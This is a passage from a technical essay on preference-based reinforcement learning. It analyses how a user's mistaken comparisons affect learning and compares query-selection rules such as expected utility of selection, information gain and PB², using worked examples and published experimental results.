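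However, a knockout tournament needs all its contestants at the start. The agent designs each challenger using the user's earlier answers, so most of the behaviours it will show don't exist when she gives her first answer. It could hold a small tournament among past winners at the end, but that would use up some of the same few dozen answers.

### Mistakes between nearly equal behaviours

A constant error rate exaggerates the harm if most mistakes occur between nearly equal behaviours, as they do under the averaged ridge model.

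Suppose the 20 challengers fall short of the best behaviour by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1.25M. The ridge model then also gives an average error rate of 10%. The best behaviour is kept no more often than under a constant error rate, but the average mistake promotes a behaviour that is 0.22M worse than the best, compared with 0.63M under the constant rate.

Small losses can add up, though, because a wrongly promoted run becomes the standard for the next comparison. Three successive mistakes of 0.2M each would leave the agent with a reference 0.6M below the best behaviour the user has seen. She would probably have noticed a difference that large if she had compared the two directly.

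### The last winner and the policy the agent returns

The agent can still return the best behaviour as its solution after that behaviour stops being the reference, because the agent returns the policy with the highest expected utility given all the answers, whichever run won the last comparison.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the user. Under the first, which is true, the old best is worth 10 and a challenger 4. The second reverses these values. The user is wrong 10% of the time, so each answer that distinguishes the hypotheses changes their odds by a factor of nine. The agent starts with even odds, and two correct answers about other pairs raise them to 81 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. The user then wrongly prefers the challenger, which lowers the odds to 9 to 1.

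The challenger is now the best so far, but its expected utility is only 4.6, compared with 9.4 for the old best. If the user stops here, the agent returns the policy that produced the old best. If she continues, that policy is a strong candidate for the next comparison, because pairing it with the new best gives an error-free EUS of 10. The user may then see a similar run and correct her mistake, even though neither she nor the agent has identified the earlier answer as wrong.

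This protection comes from the other answers. If the first answer had been the mistake, the odds would have been 9 to 1 against the truth, and the agent would have returned the wrong policy. One correct answer would then have restored even odds, and a second would have put the old best ahead.

Pooling the answers also takes fewer questions than repeating each one. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) studies programs that propose a complete solution, such as a ranking of n items, and learn from the user's corrections. For a ranking, the user can point out two neighbouring items in the wrong order. A program that only swaps those two items each time is doing bubble sort, and the number of corrections it needs grows with n². A program that keeps track of all possible rankings and proposes one near the middle of them needs a number that grows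 only with n log n.

When some corrections are wrong, the program gives each ranking a weight and lowers it when a correction contradicts the ranking, instead of discarding the ranking. If a correction is right with probability p, the main term in the number of corrections needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a single right-or-wrong outcome. With 10% errors, this factor is about 1.9, and it holds even if the wrong corrections are deliberately misleading. The result assumes the program knows p and can find a proposal that divides the total weight about evenly. A correction to a ranking can also contain more information than the one bit the robot receives.

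An agent can also keep several reference behaviours instead of one. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), the agent keeps a set of undominated behaviours, meaning those that have not lost a comparison. In each round, it generates ten new runs with a partly random policy and selects those with the highest estimated utility. It compares these with members of the set, and a new run replaces any member it beats. A wrong answer can still remove the best run from the set, but the other members remain as references. Like Akrour's agent, this one also learns its utility function from all the answers.

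Wirth and colleagues chose this design mainly so that the agent could learn without a model of its environment. Their simulated users compared runs by the true sum of rewards and made no mistakes, so the experiments do not show how well the larger set protects against mistaken answers.

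## Why mistakes are likely early, and how the agent's trust changes their number

Akrour and colleagues expect users to make many of their mistakes in the first rounds, before the agent has anything good to show. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The first behaviours the agent shows are all poor.
2. Poor behaviours are hard to rank.
3. When two behaviours are hard to rank, the user often picks the worse one.
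4. A wrong answer distorts the agent's model of her utility.
5. An agent with a distorted model proposes more poor behaviours.

The fifth step leads back to the first, so a bad start could keep itself going. In Programming by Feedback, Akrour and colleagues add that a user who sees no progress may become discouraged and answer less consistently, which would make the next behaviours even worse.

### Poor behaviours and close behaviours

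Whether the first behaviours are poor depends on the task. In the early version of the grid experiment, Akrour and colleagues recorded which cells the agent visited. The agent mostly stayed near its starting cell during the first 15 rounds, then went further and favoured the corner with the goal between rounds 16 and 30. The simulated user in that version never made a mistake, so an agent can start slowly even when every answer is correct. The pole-balancing agent needed only two comparisons, so it had almost no early phase.

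Sebag and colleagues say that users make mistakes when the behaviours are close and when they are equally bad. But the ridge, Gaussian and Luce-Shepard models take only the margin between the behaviours' utilities into account. Under these models, a user finds runs worth 1 and 2 as easy to rank as runs worth 9 and 10, so poor behaviours are hard to rank only if they are also close in utility.

On the 25-cell grid they are close, because the weight of a cell halves with each step away from the goal. The agent starts in the centre, four steps from the goal. The table compares runs that walk towards the goal and settle at different distances from it. Behaviours are described by discounted shares of time, and the margins are averages that include the time spent walking. M_E is the margin beyond which the simulated user makes no mistakes.

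| Best so far settles | Challenger settles | Margin | Chance of a mistake, M_E = ¼ | M_E = ½ | M_E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps from the goal | 3 steps | 0.04 | 26% | 35% | 41% |
| 3 steps | 2 steps | 0.08 | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 steps | 1 step | 0.14 | 6% | 18% | 29% |
| 1 step | At the goal | 0.25 | 0 | 8% | 20% |

The simulated user therefore makes more mistakes early on, but this follows from the weights the experimenters chose. If the weight fell by the same amount with each step, from 1 at the goal to 0 in the opposite corner, a user with M_E = ¼ would make a mistake 27% of the time in the first of these comparisons and 31% in the last. The argument that mistakes come early is strongest for tasks where nearly everything is worthless until the agent gets close to the solution.

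Research on human decisions supports the idea that choosing between options of similar value is difficult, but there is less support for the idea that choosing between bad options is. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* reports two studies in which people chose faster when the options differed more in value and when their total value was higher. *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance during patch-leaving versus value-guided decisions* also found faster choices when the difference was larger, but no significant effect of total value.

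But a slow choice isn't necessarily wrong. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed data from 40 earlier studies. People tended to take longer to choose between two options they liked less, but accuracy did not consistently depend on how good the options were overall, apart from effects of simple visual or other stimuli. A user who watches two useless runs may therefore hesitate without being more likely to pick the wrong one than if she had watched two good runs that differed by the same amount.

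She may also have no preference. In the trials with the e-puck, Akrour and colleagues noticed that the new run and the best so far were sometimes equally unsuitable, so they let the user say so. The agent treats this third answer as if she had given both of the others, and multiplies the probability of each weight vector w by the ridge probability of "better" and by that of "worse". The product of these two ridge probabilities is largest for a w that makes the two runs equal. It falls by a factor of 3.5 for a w that puts them half of M apart, and to zero for a w that puts them M or more apart.

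This spares an indifferent user from having to guess. However, if she gives the third answer whenever both runs fail, the agent learns that a bad run and a very bad one are worth the same. Akrour and colleagues warn that if the user calls everything except the exact target equally bad, her answers give the agent no direction in which to search.

### How much harm a wrong answer to a near tie can do

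A mistake between two nearly equal runs can be harmful, even though the user loses little by picking the slightly worse one and the noise model gives little weight to answers at small margins. This is because the agent uses the margin that each w implies, which can be large even if the true margin is tiny.

Suppose the best so far stays in the starting cell and the challenger moves one step away from the goal and settles there. The best so far is truly better by 0.02, and a user with M_E = ¼ wrongly picks the challenger 35% of the time. If the agent also assumes a limit of ¼, this mistake divides the odds of the true w against a rival w by 1.8 when the challenger is better by 0.02 under the rival. It divides them by 2.8 when the challenger is better by ¼ or more under the rival, because the user would then be certain to pick the challenger.

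At an exact tie, one answer can raise the odds of a rival w against the true w by a factor of at most two. The user answers at random, so the true w gives either answer a probability of one half, and no rival can give it more than one. These factors multiply over several answers. For example, suppose the user makes four comparisons between runs that settle in five different cells, and we ignore the time spent walking. Whatever she answers, some w on the sphere makes all four answers correct by more than ¼. If she guessed each time, the odds of this w against the true one have risen by a factor of 16.

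A rival w chosen in advance would probably have been ruled out, because it would have had to match all four guesses. But the sphere has 25 dimensions, so some w always happens to fit the first few answers.

The agent also overestimates at first how easy its questions are. Under a uniform distribution over w, the average absolute difference between the two runs in the example is 0.21, about ten times the true margin. After the wrong answer, an agent with a limit of ¼ expects the challenger to be better by 0.20, while a more cautious agent with a limit of 1 expects it to be better by 0.13. A correct answer would have produced an equally exaggerated estimate, but in the right direction.

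It is less clear that such an error makes the next behaviour worse. On the grid, the agent has learned something false about two poor cells, but the features don't record which cells are neighbours, so its estimates for the unvisited cells haven't changed. Those cells are still the most promising challengers, as they would have been after a correct answer. The error would matter more if it concerned features that good and bad runs share. This happened with the e-puck, where a mistake raised the weight of having nothing in sight.

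### Near ties at the end of a run

Akrour and colleagues expect difficulties in the last rounds too. By then the agent shows good behaviours that hardly differ, so the user can easily rank them wrongly.

She may also take less care. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes a "speed-value trade-off", in which people accept a little inaccuracy to avoid getting stuck on a difficult choice. The hypothesis predicts faster decisions as the options get better. This would be sensible for a user choosing between two good runs, since either would be acceptable.

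A late mistake usually does less harm than an early one, even at the same margin, because the agent already has many other answers that limit its influence on the posterior, and it can misdirect only the few questions that remain. But few answers remain to correct it, so a mistake in the last round can still determine which of two nearly level policies the agent chooses, though the loss is small if both are good.

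Near ties late in training can also cause trouble, even when the user makes no mistakes. In the early grid experiment, the agent kept exploring late in training, perhaps because the simulated user gave no credit for staying at the goal. Akrour and colleagues concluded that users need to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour.

### Six combinations of competence and trust

The main evidence for the loop comes from the grid experiment that Akrour and colleagues first reported in 2013. The simulated user compared 300-step runs by their true utility and made mistakes according to the ridge model. The experiment varied her true limit, M_E, and the limit the agent assumed, M_A. A larger M_E means a less competent user, so the agent underestimates her competence when M_A is above M_E.

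Both limits could be ¼, ½ or 1, but M_A was never smaller than M_E. This left six combinations:

| | M_A = ¼ | M_A = ½ | M_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_E = ¼ | Accurate trust | Too little trust | Far too little trust |
| M_E = ½ | Not run | Accurate trust | Too little trust |
| M_E = 1 | Not run | Not run | Accurate trust |

Akrour and colleagues averaged the results for each combination over 21 runs of up to 60 answers. They measured the true utility of the agent's policy after each answer and, for four of the combinations, the share of answers that were mistaken.

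On this grid, the speed of learning depended more on the user's competence than on the agent's estimate of it. An agent that greatly underestimated a competent user (M_E = ¼, M_A = 1) learned faster than one that correctly judged a less competent user (M_E = M_A = ½).

More surprisingly, the simulated user made more mistakes when M_A was 1 than when it was ¼, even though M_E was ¼ in both cases. Her chance of a mistake depends only on M_E and the margin, so the cautious agent, with M_A at 1, must have shown her comparisons with smaller margins.

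The agent's caution affects the comparisons only through the posterior, because the agent scores each question as if the next answer would be correct. At a margin of 0.14, a correct answer improves the odds of the true w over its opposite by a factor of 16 when M_A = ¼, but only by 2.4 when M_A = 1. The cautious agent therefore needs more answers to learn where the good cells are, and meanwhile keeps showing poor runs, which on this grid are close in utility and hard to rank.

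Akrour and colleagues describe this as a cumulative advantage or disadvantage. An agent that trusts a competent user learns quickly and soon asks questions she can answer, while one that doubts her asks questions that make her look unreliable. When both limits were ¼, the share of mistakes fell so quickly that they thought it followed a different pattern than in the other settings.

The grid's weights probably explain this rapid fall. Once the best so far is a typical run that stays at the goal, a challenger that settles anywhere else loses by about 0.25 or more. A user with M_E = ¼ then makes almost no mistakes, while a user with M_E = 1 still gets up to a fifth of these comparisons wrong. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the ridge model's cut-off, and a Gaussian or Luce-Shepard user would probably not improve so abruptly.

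### What the six combinations leave open

The 2014 paper claims that underestimating the user increases her mistakes whatever her true competence. Its plot of mistakes supports this only for the most competent user. The other two curves, for M_E = ½ and M_E = 1, both use M_A = 1, so they show how competence affects the number of mistakes at one level of trust.

The plot also shows the share of mistakes over all answers up to a given round, which makes it hard to see when they happened. If the share is 30% after ten answers and 20% after twenty, the user made three mistakes in the first ten answers and one in the next ten. Her error rate over the last ten answers is 10%, half of what the curve shows. The first points are also uncertain, because after one answer each rests on only 21 comparisons. With a true error rate of 40%, chance alone would typically shift such a point by about 11 percentage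 points.

The experiment also doesn't test whether an early mistake does more harm than a late one, because a larger M_E makes the user less reliable throughout the run. One could isolate the effect of timing by giving two groups of agents the same number of wrong answers at the same margins, early in the run for one group and late for the other.

The results on the other tasks are inconclusive. On the pole task, Akrour and colleagues found that about two comparisons were enough under all six combinations, which is too few for a loop to develop. On the bicycle task, performance declined gradually as noise increased, but the reported result doesn't separate the effect of the user's competence from that of the agent's trust. All these users were simulated, and Akrour noted in 2024 that most benchmarks in the field still rely on simulated users and that little is known about how well they match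 real ones.

### If the agent trusts the user too much

Akrour and colleagues didn't run the three combinations in which the agent overestimates the user. Correct answers would then move the posterior quickly, as they do for a competent user. But the user could also make a mistake at a margin above M_A, which would give the true w a probability of zero.

On the grid, this danger is greater when a run first reaches the goal than in the very first rounds. Suppose M_E is 1 and M_A is ¼. Two runs that settle at least two steps from the goal differ by less than 0.17, so a mistake in comparing them can't eliminate the true w. The first run that reaches the goal beats a run that stays in the starting cell by 0.51 on average, so a mistake there can eliminate the true w, and this user wrongly prefers the old run 7% of the time.

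If she does, the agent rules out every w that puts the two runs at least ¼ apart in the right direction. The nearest remaining vectors are about 14 degrees from the true w. They still give the goal the highest weight, but they greatly overrate the starting cell. One such mistake might therefore do little harm to the final policy, while several could push the agent towards vectors that no longer favour the goal. The agent would also be confident in its distorted model, since it would treat the remaining answers as highly reliable.

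A related experiment in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) did test what happens when an agent trusts the user too much. It used the logistic model, in which a coefficient β sets how reliable the user is, as γ does in the Luce-Shepard formula. Simulated users with different values of β gave feedback on small grids with coloured cells. One agent always assumed β = 1, and another first estimated β from feedback on rewards it already knew. Each agent then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward.

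Overestimating the user's reliability led to much worse policies, while underestimating it did less harm. Three proofs help to explain the difference:

- If the user never makes a mistake, the true reward fits her answers as well as any other, whatever value of β the agent assumes.
- The higher the assumed β, the more the agent concentrates its belief on a few rewards.
- If the user makes a mistake, the probability of her answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

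The ridge model would be less forgiving, since it can rule out the true w altogether.

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to guess too low. This advice seems to conflict with the grid experiment, where too little trust led to more mistakes. But in their first set of tests, they chose the questions at random, so a cautious agent couldn't make its own questions worse.

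In further tests, the agent could ask for a comparison, a demonstration or a signal to stop the robot. It used either the correct β or the default value of 1, set separately for choosing the question and for interpreting the answer. When comparisons were much more reliable than the default implied, using the correct β to choose the question made a large difference. When the default overestimated the user's reliability on every type of feedback, the value used to interpret the answer had a significant effect.

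An agent can therefore choose worse questions if it trusts the user too little, and misinterpret the answers if it trusts the user too much. This is consistent with both experiments, although Ghosal's agent chose between types of feedback and Akrour's chose which behaviour to show. Sebag and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the robot work, that "a bit of care is helpful; not too much".

The right amount of care is difficult to learn from the answers alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task for which the agent already knows what the user should prefer. Without one, doubling every reward and halving β would leave all the predicted answers unchanged. Fixing the length of w, as Akrour's methods do, removes this ambiguity, but a few dozen answers still contain little information about the noise.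 As Akrour and colleagues note, the agent also can't tell whether a user's preferences serve her goal or are merely consistent with each other. More answers wouldn't help, because a user who consistently rewards the wrong thing would still look competent.

### One mistake in five e-puck runs

The only people who gave answers in the e-puck experiment were its authors. After five answers, all five runs had produced a policy that reached the goal. The weights of some other states rose and then fell, because the robot had to pass through them to reach the goal.

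Akrour and colleagues noticed a later drop in average performance, checked the logs, and found that in one run the user had preferred a behaviour that spent significantly less time in the goal state. This was the wrong third answer, and the method recovered from it one round later. But they place the drop at the sixth step, and the two accounts don't explain how a mistake corrected so quickly could cause a drop three rounds after it was made.

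The third answer came early, but the mistake doesn't fit the argument about early mistakes very well, because the two runs weren't equally poor. One had spent much more time at the goal, and the user should have been able to see the difference. She may have misremembered the best so far, been distracted, or pressed the wrong sensor, none of which depends on how much better one run was than the other.

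The experiment is also too small to estimate an error rate. The plots cover seven answers per run, or about 35 in total, and one mistake among them (3%) is compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 15%. The recovery happened on an easy task. The robot could reach its target without losing sight of it, so it had little need to return to the "nothing in sight" state that the mistake had favoured. No e-puck runs without the noise model were published for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much the model contributed.

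### Changes in the user over a session

Even if a real user's error rate fell during training, better questions might not be the cause. She might be getting used to the robot or working out what she wants. Her error rate could also rise, since watching long runs is boring, as Sebag and colleagues acknowledge. To separate these effects from the effect of better questions, an experimenter would have to show her some of the same pairs at the beginning and end of a session and check whether her answers agree. Because the questions would be identical, any change in her answers would come from her.

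The studies discussed here offer only indirect evidence. In *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance*, people answered faster as the trials went on. Either practice or a loss of patience would explain this, and the speed of an answer doesn't show whether it is consistent with earlier ones.

Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to make five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The participants' answers were close to optimal, so estimating their reliability brought little benefit. This suggests that people can rank behaviours well when the task is simple and they know what to look for. However, the experimenters had told them which reward to pursue, whereas a robot's user may still be forming her preferences when she answers the first questions. The reported results also combine all the answers without comparing the first with the last.

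Session length matters more for neural reward models, which need hundreds of answers. According to Akrour, people in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. Several people shared the work, so a change in the error rate could also have come from a change of user.

Akrour notes that deep methods, which pick their questions from past runs, may also ask poor questions if these runs are too similar, especially at the start. One remedy is to let the agent explore without a reward before it asks anything, so that the first questions can draw on more varied runs. In tests on simulated robots that learn to walk, this reduced the amount of feedback the agent needed. Cheng and colleagues also address the early phase, using a warm start for the reward model to keep errors in filtering the answers from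 accumulating.

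## Choosing comparisons that are informative and that the user can answer

An agent can't stop its user from making mistakes, but it can choose which comparisons to ask her to make. Expected utility of selection (EUS) is one rule for choosing them. Research on robots and on Bayesian optimisation has produced several others, and *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) collects five of these in a software library. The rules use different criteria for a good question, as a small example shows.

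### Five behaviours and four hypotheses

Suppose the agent can show the best behaviour so far and four others, C to F. It considers four hypotheses about the user.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Best so far | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 15% | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 35% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 35% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

C and D both beat the best so far under the first two hypotheses and lose to it under the other two. E and F lose to it under all four. The user follows the Luce-Shepard model with γ = 1, so she answers wrongly 12% of the time at a margin of 2, 1.8% at a margin of 4 and 0.7% at a margin of 5.

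If the agent had to stop now, it would return the best so far, because C and D have an expected utility of only 4.8 each. It needs to find out whether C and D are better than the best so far.

### Expected improvement can ignore the best so far

Expected improvement comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where each evaluation returns a number instead of a comparison. Adapted to pairs, the score is

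EI(x, y) = E[max(0, max(w·x, w·y) − I)],

where I is the highest expected utility of any behaviour already shown. In the example, I is 6. C and D together score 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, because one of them is worth 10 under either of the first two hypotheses. The best so far and C together score 0.9. The agent therefore asks the user to compare C with D.

The trouble is that it will go on asking this question forever. Apart from E and F and a change of scale, the example is the one that *qEUBO* uses to prove that expected improvement can fail to converge. The proof has four steps:

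1. The margin between C and D is 2 under every hypothesis. If the user picks C, hypotheses 1 and 3 gain probability in the same proportion, and 2 and 4 lose it in the same proportion.
2. The first two hypotheses therefore keep a combined probability of 30%, whatever she answers and however often.
3. Even if the agent became certain that C is better than D, C would have an expected utility of only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. I stays at 6.
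4. The score of C and D stays at 1.2, and no pair that includes the best so far can reach it. The agent asks about C and D again.

The agent always recommends the best so far, which is on average 1.2 worse than the best behaviour, even after a thousand questions. The cause is the zero in the EI formula, which counts no improvement when C and D are both worse than the best so far, although a user who had to choose between them would end up with something worse than she already had. EUS counts that loss, so it scores the pair of C and D at only 5.8, and the pair of C and the best so far at 6.9.

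An agent that always shows the best so far can't fall into this trap. Since the larger of two numbers is the first plus any amount by which the second exceeds it,

EUS(b, u) = EU(b) + E[max(0, w·u − w·b)].

With b fixed, the challenger with the highest EUS also has the highest expected improvement over b, provided the improvement is measured against b's utility under each w. Nielsen and colleagues used this version of expected improvement in 2014 to adjust hearing aids. Akrour and colleagues' design, chosen to spare the user a second viewing, therefore also prevents this failure.

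The failure can matter outside a constructed example. In one test, *qEUBO* started with many comparisons between a nearly optimal option and random ones, as might happen when a user wants to improve on a product already in use. Expected improvement stalled, while the paper's own criterion kept making progress. On most of the paper's ordinary test problems, expected improvement came second. I is low at first, so the zero rarely applies and the two rules choose similar pairs.

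### Volume removal and identical behaviours

Volume removal extends the idea of cutting the version space in half to users who make mistakes. Let m be the probability, averaged over the posterior, that the user picks the first behaviour. If she does, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of that answer, and before rescaling the total falls from 1 to m. The answer has removed a volume of 1 − m. If she picks the second behaviour, it removes m. The expected volume removed is

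m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m).

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) instead uses the smaller of m and 1 − m. Both scores depend only on m and are highest when m is one half.

One way to make m equal to one half is to show the same behaviour twice. The user can only guess, so every w gives each answer a probability of one half. Her answer halves the probability of every w, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores the posterior to what it was before. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that such a pair always achieves the highest possible score.

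Near-identical pairs score almost as well. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is learning how fast to move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser rarely finds the true maximum. It usually stops at another pair, which may be more informative.

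### Information gain and questions that are easy to answer

Volume removal ignores why the agent can't predict the answer. The agent may be unsure what the user wants, or the user may be unable to tell the two behaviours apart. Information gain separates these by subtracting the user's own uncertainty:

IG = H(m) − E_w[H(p_w)].

Here p_w is the probability that a user with weights w picks the first behaviour, and H is the same entropy function as for corrections to a ranking, which is one bit for a coin flip and zero for a certain answer. The first term measures how uncertain the agent is about the user's answer, and the second measures how uncertain that answer would still be if the agent knew her weights.

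If the two behaviours are identical, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. The gain is close to one bit if half the probable users would certainly pick the first behaviour and the other half would certainly pick the second. The rule therefore favours easy questions without a separate term for easiness. Computing the gain takes about as much work as computing volume removal.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated environments: a simple linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. The agent chose its comparisons from 500,000 random pairs, and 100 simulated users answered according to the logistic model. In all four environments, the agent learned the users' weights faster with information gain than with volume removal, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave far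 fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on.

The early reduction is encouraging because Akrour and colleagues expected the first questions to be the hardest. A plausible explanation is that while the posterior is wide, many pairs have a large margin whose direction the agent doesn't know. Once the posterior has narrowed, the probable weight vectors give most large margins the same direction, and only near ties remain uncertain. But the rule can choose easy questions only if the pool contains them, which it won't if the agent can so far produce only poor runs of similar quality. And compared with random questions, information gain reduced wrong answers only slightly, so much of its advantage over volume removal came from volume removal's tendency to choose hard questions.

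The study with people also supports information gain. Fifteen participants judged the simulated car and the tossing robot, and twelve judged a real robot arm. They answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain.

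These ratings measure how easy the questions felt, not how often people answered wrongly. Bıyık and colleagues had asked the participants to rank the features beforehand so that they would answer consistently, which many real users would not do. They acknowledge that how well the method works depends on how good its model of the user is. If behaviours with a large margin are hard to compare for some other reason, such as having little in common, the rule will treat a hard question as an easy one.

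Information gain has a different weakness when the agent only needs to find the best behaviour. In the example, the question with the highest information gain is E against F. The margin is 5 and both answers are equally likely, so the gain is 0.94 bits. But E and F are both worse than the best so far, and the answer can't change what the agent returns. This problem led Akrour and colleagues to distinguish their goal from learning the whole preference function.

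The agent can avoid it by measuring information about which behaviour is best instead of about w. Comparing the best so far with C then gains 0.56 bits, while comparing E with F gains only 0.28. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in 2021. Their rule was the slow competitor in *qEUBO*'s tests because it has to approximate a difficult integral.

### Two draws from the posterior

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, doesn't score pairs at all. The agent draws a weight vector from the posterior and finds the best behaviour for it:

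x = argmax_u w₁·u, y = argmax_u w₂·u, with w₁ and w₂ drawn independently.

It then asks the user to compare x and y. For a robot, each question requires solving two ordinary reinforcement learning problems, but no search over pairs. Each behaviour is also the best one for some plausible user. That matters if the user has to experience the behaviours while the agent learns, as in Tucker and colleagues' work on exoskeletons, where the wearer tries two ways of walking and says which was more comfortable.

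The two draws can return the same behaviour, which leaves the user with nothing to compare. In the example, the best so far wins under hypotheses 3 and 4, so each draw has a 70% chance of returning it, and the two draws match 53.5% of the time. The agent can draw again, but repeats become more common as the posterior narrows.

Posterior sampling also leaves out policies that are good compromises but aren't the best under any single hypothesis. In the earlier example with four policies, it would never show policy B, which had the highest EUS.

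Two related rules choose the weight vectors deliberately. Katz and colleagues look for two probable vectors that disagree as much as possible and show the user the best behaviour for each. Wilde and colleagues pick vectors with high regret between them. In their library paper, Bıyık and colleagues note that regret and Thompson sampling need fewer answers when the goal is to find the best behaviour rather than to learn the whole reward function.

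### Which question each rule asks

The table gives the scores for four questions. The last column shows how much an answer raises the expected utility of the behaviour the agent returns, allowing for mistaken answers.

| Question | Expected improvement | Volume removal | Information gain | Asked by posterior sampling | EUS | Chance of a mistake | Gain from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
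| Best so far against itself | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 49% | 6 | She can only guess | 0 |
| Best so far against C or D | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.58 bits | 42% | 6.9 | 7% | 0.74 |
| C against D | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits | 4.5% | 5.8 | 12% | 0 |
| E against F | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 bits | Never | 5 | 0.7% | 0 |

(In the remaining 4.5% of cases, posterior sampling draws C twice or D twice.)

Only the comparison between the best behaviour so far and C or D is useful, and EUS is the only rule that is sure to choose it. Volume removal gives its top score to the three useless questions, and it scores the easiest question no higher than one with no right answer. Information gain selects the question that the user is least likely to answer wrongly, even though an easy question has little value if its answer doesn't matter.

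The last column does judge the rules by the goal EUS was designed for. The answer about E and F would be useful if the robot later had to work where only those two were possible. In its error-free form, EUS has no term for the user's uncertainty, so only the size of the margin steers it away from hard questions. Here that is enough to keep the chance of a mistake at 7%, because a challenger can score well only if it might beat the best so far by a lot.

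### Deciding whether to ask at all

All these rules pick the best available question, even if it isn't worth the user's time. *Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, and the agent stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty can reflect how long the question takes to answer or how hard the pair is to interpret.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies the same idea to a robot already at work. Before deployment, the robot learns how valuable each action is for many possible tasks. At each step, it estimates how much the user's choice between two actions would improve its next decision, and it asks only if this estimate exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation with a simulated expert, the method scored higher and asked fewer questions on average than an agent that asked at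 random times and one that asked whenever it was uncertain.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, prove a limit on the number of questions asked under a related rule. Their agent keeps every model that fits the past answers well enough and asks only if these models disagree about the best action. It asks at most on the order of d²/Δ² questions, ignoring logarithmic terms, where d measures how complex the models are and Δ is the smallest preference for the best action over any other. An agent following this rule would never ask about E and F, since no hypothesis makes either of them best.

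An agent that stops asking questions when the value of one more answer is below a threshold can also stop too soon, as in the earlier case where one answer was worth nothing but two together were worth something.

### PB²: agents that learn to behave differently

The rules so far assume that the agent has a usable posterior and a varied set of behaviours, but in deep reinforcement learning it often has neither. An agent that maximises its current reward model produces runs that look alike, so even the best pair among them may be a near tie. *PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tries to produce better pairs by training several agents at once.

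PB² uses three agents and a single reward model. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two receive

r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s),

where r is the learned reward and q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to agent i when it sees state s. An agent earns more if it visits states that give away which agent it is. It receives this bonus only while its total learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. After each update of the reward model, PB² suspends the bonus for a while so that all the agents can adjust to the new rewards. The two explorers also start again from a copy of the anchor's networks after each round of questions.

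The bonus serves much the same purpose as the diversity term in the 2011 method, and it also rewards any difference in the states visited, whether or not the user cares about it. The main addition is the 90% rule, which keeps an agent from becoming useless as it becomes different.

Driss and colleagues tested PB² with a program that prefers the run with the higher true return, R. It answers at random when the two runs are too similar:

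|R₁ − R₂| < ε · max(R₁, R₂).

The program never makes a mistake when ε = 0, but when ε = 0.1 it guesses whenever the two returns differ by less than a tenth of the higher one.

The tests used four simulated walking and running tasks, with 100 to 1,000 answers. PB² did about as well as QPA, a leading single-agent method, when ε was 0, but its performance fell less than QPA's as ε rose. The largest reported difference was on a two-legged walker with 100 answers and ε = 0.1. PB² reached a return of about 750 there, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE, an earlier method that draws its questions from older runs.

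The error rule's threshold grows with the return, so the rule doesn't match the early difficulties that Akrour and colleagues described. At ε = 0.1, the program ranks runs worth 10 and 20 without error but guesses between runs worth 480 and 500. It therefore judges small differences most reliably when both runs are poor. The results show that PB² copes well with near ties, but they don't test the argument that poor first behaviours cause mistakes. Driss and colleagues also report returns rather than the share of answers that were guesses, and no people judged whether the runs were easier to tell apart.

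The navigation tasks used far fewer answers. The table gives average returns over five runs, and higher is better. The last column is for PB² without the diversity bonus and with a separate reward network for each agent.

| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | Separate reward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −321 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 | −285 | −168 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 | −235 | −214 |
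| Open square | 10 | −127 | −112 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 30 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 73 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 118 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 107 |

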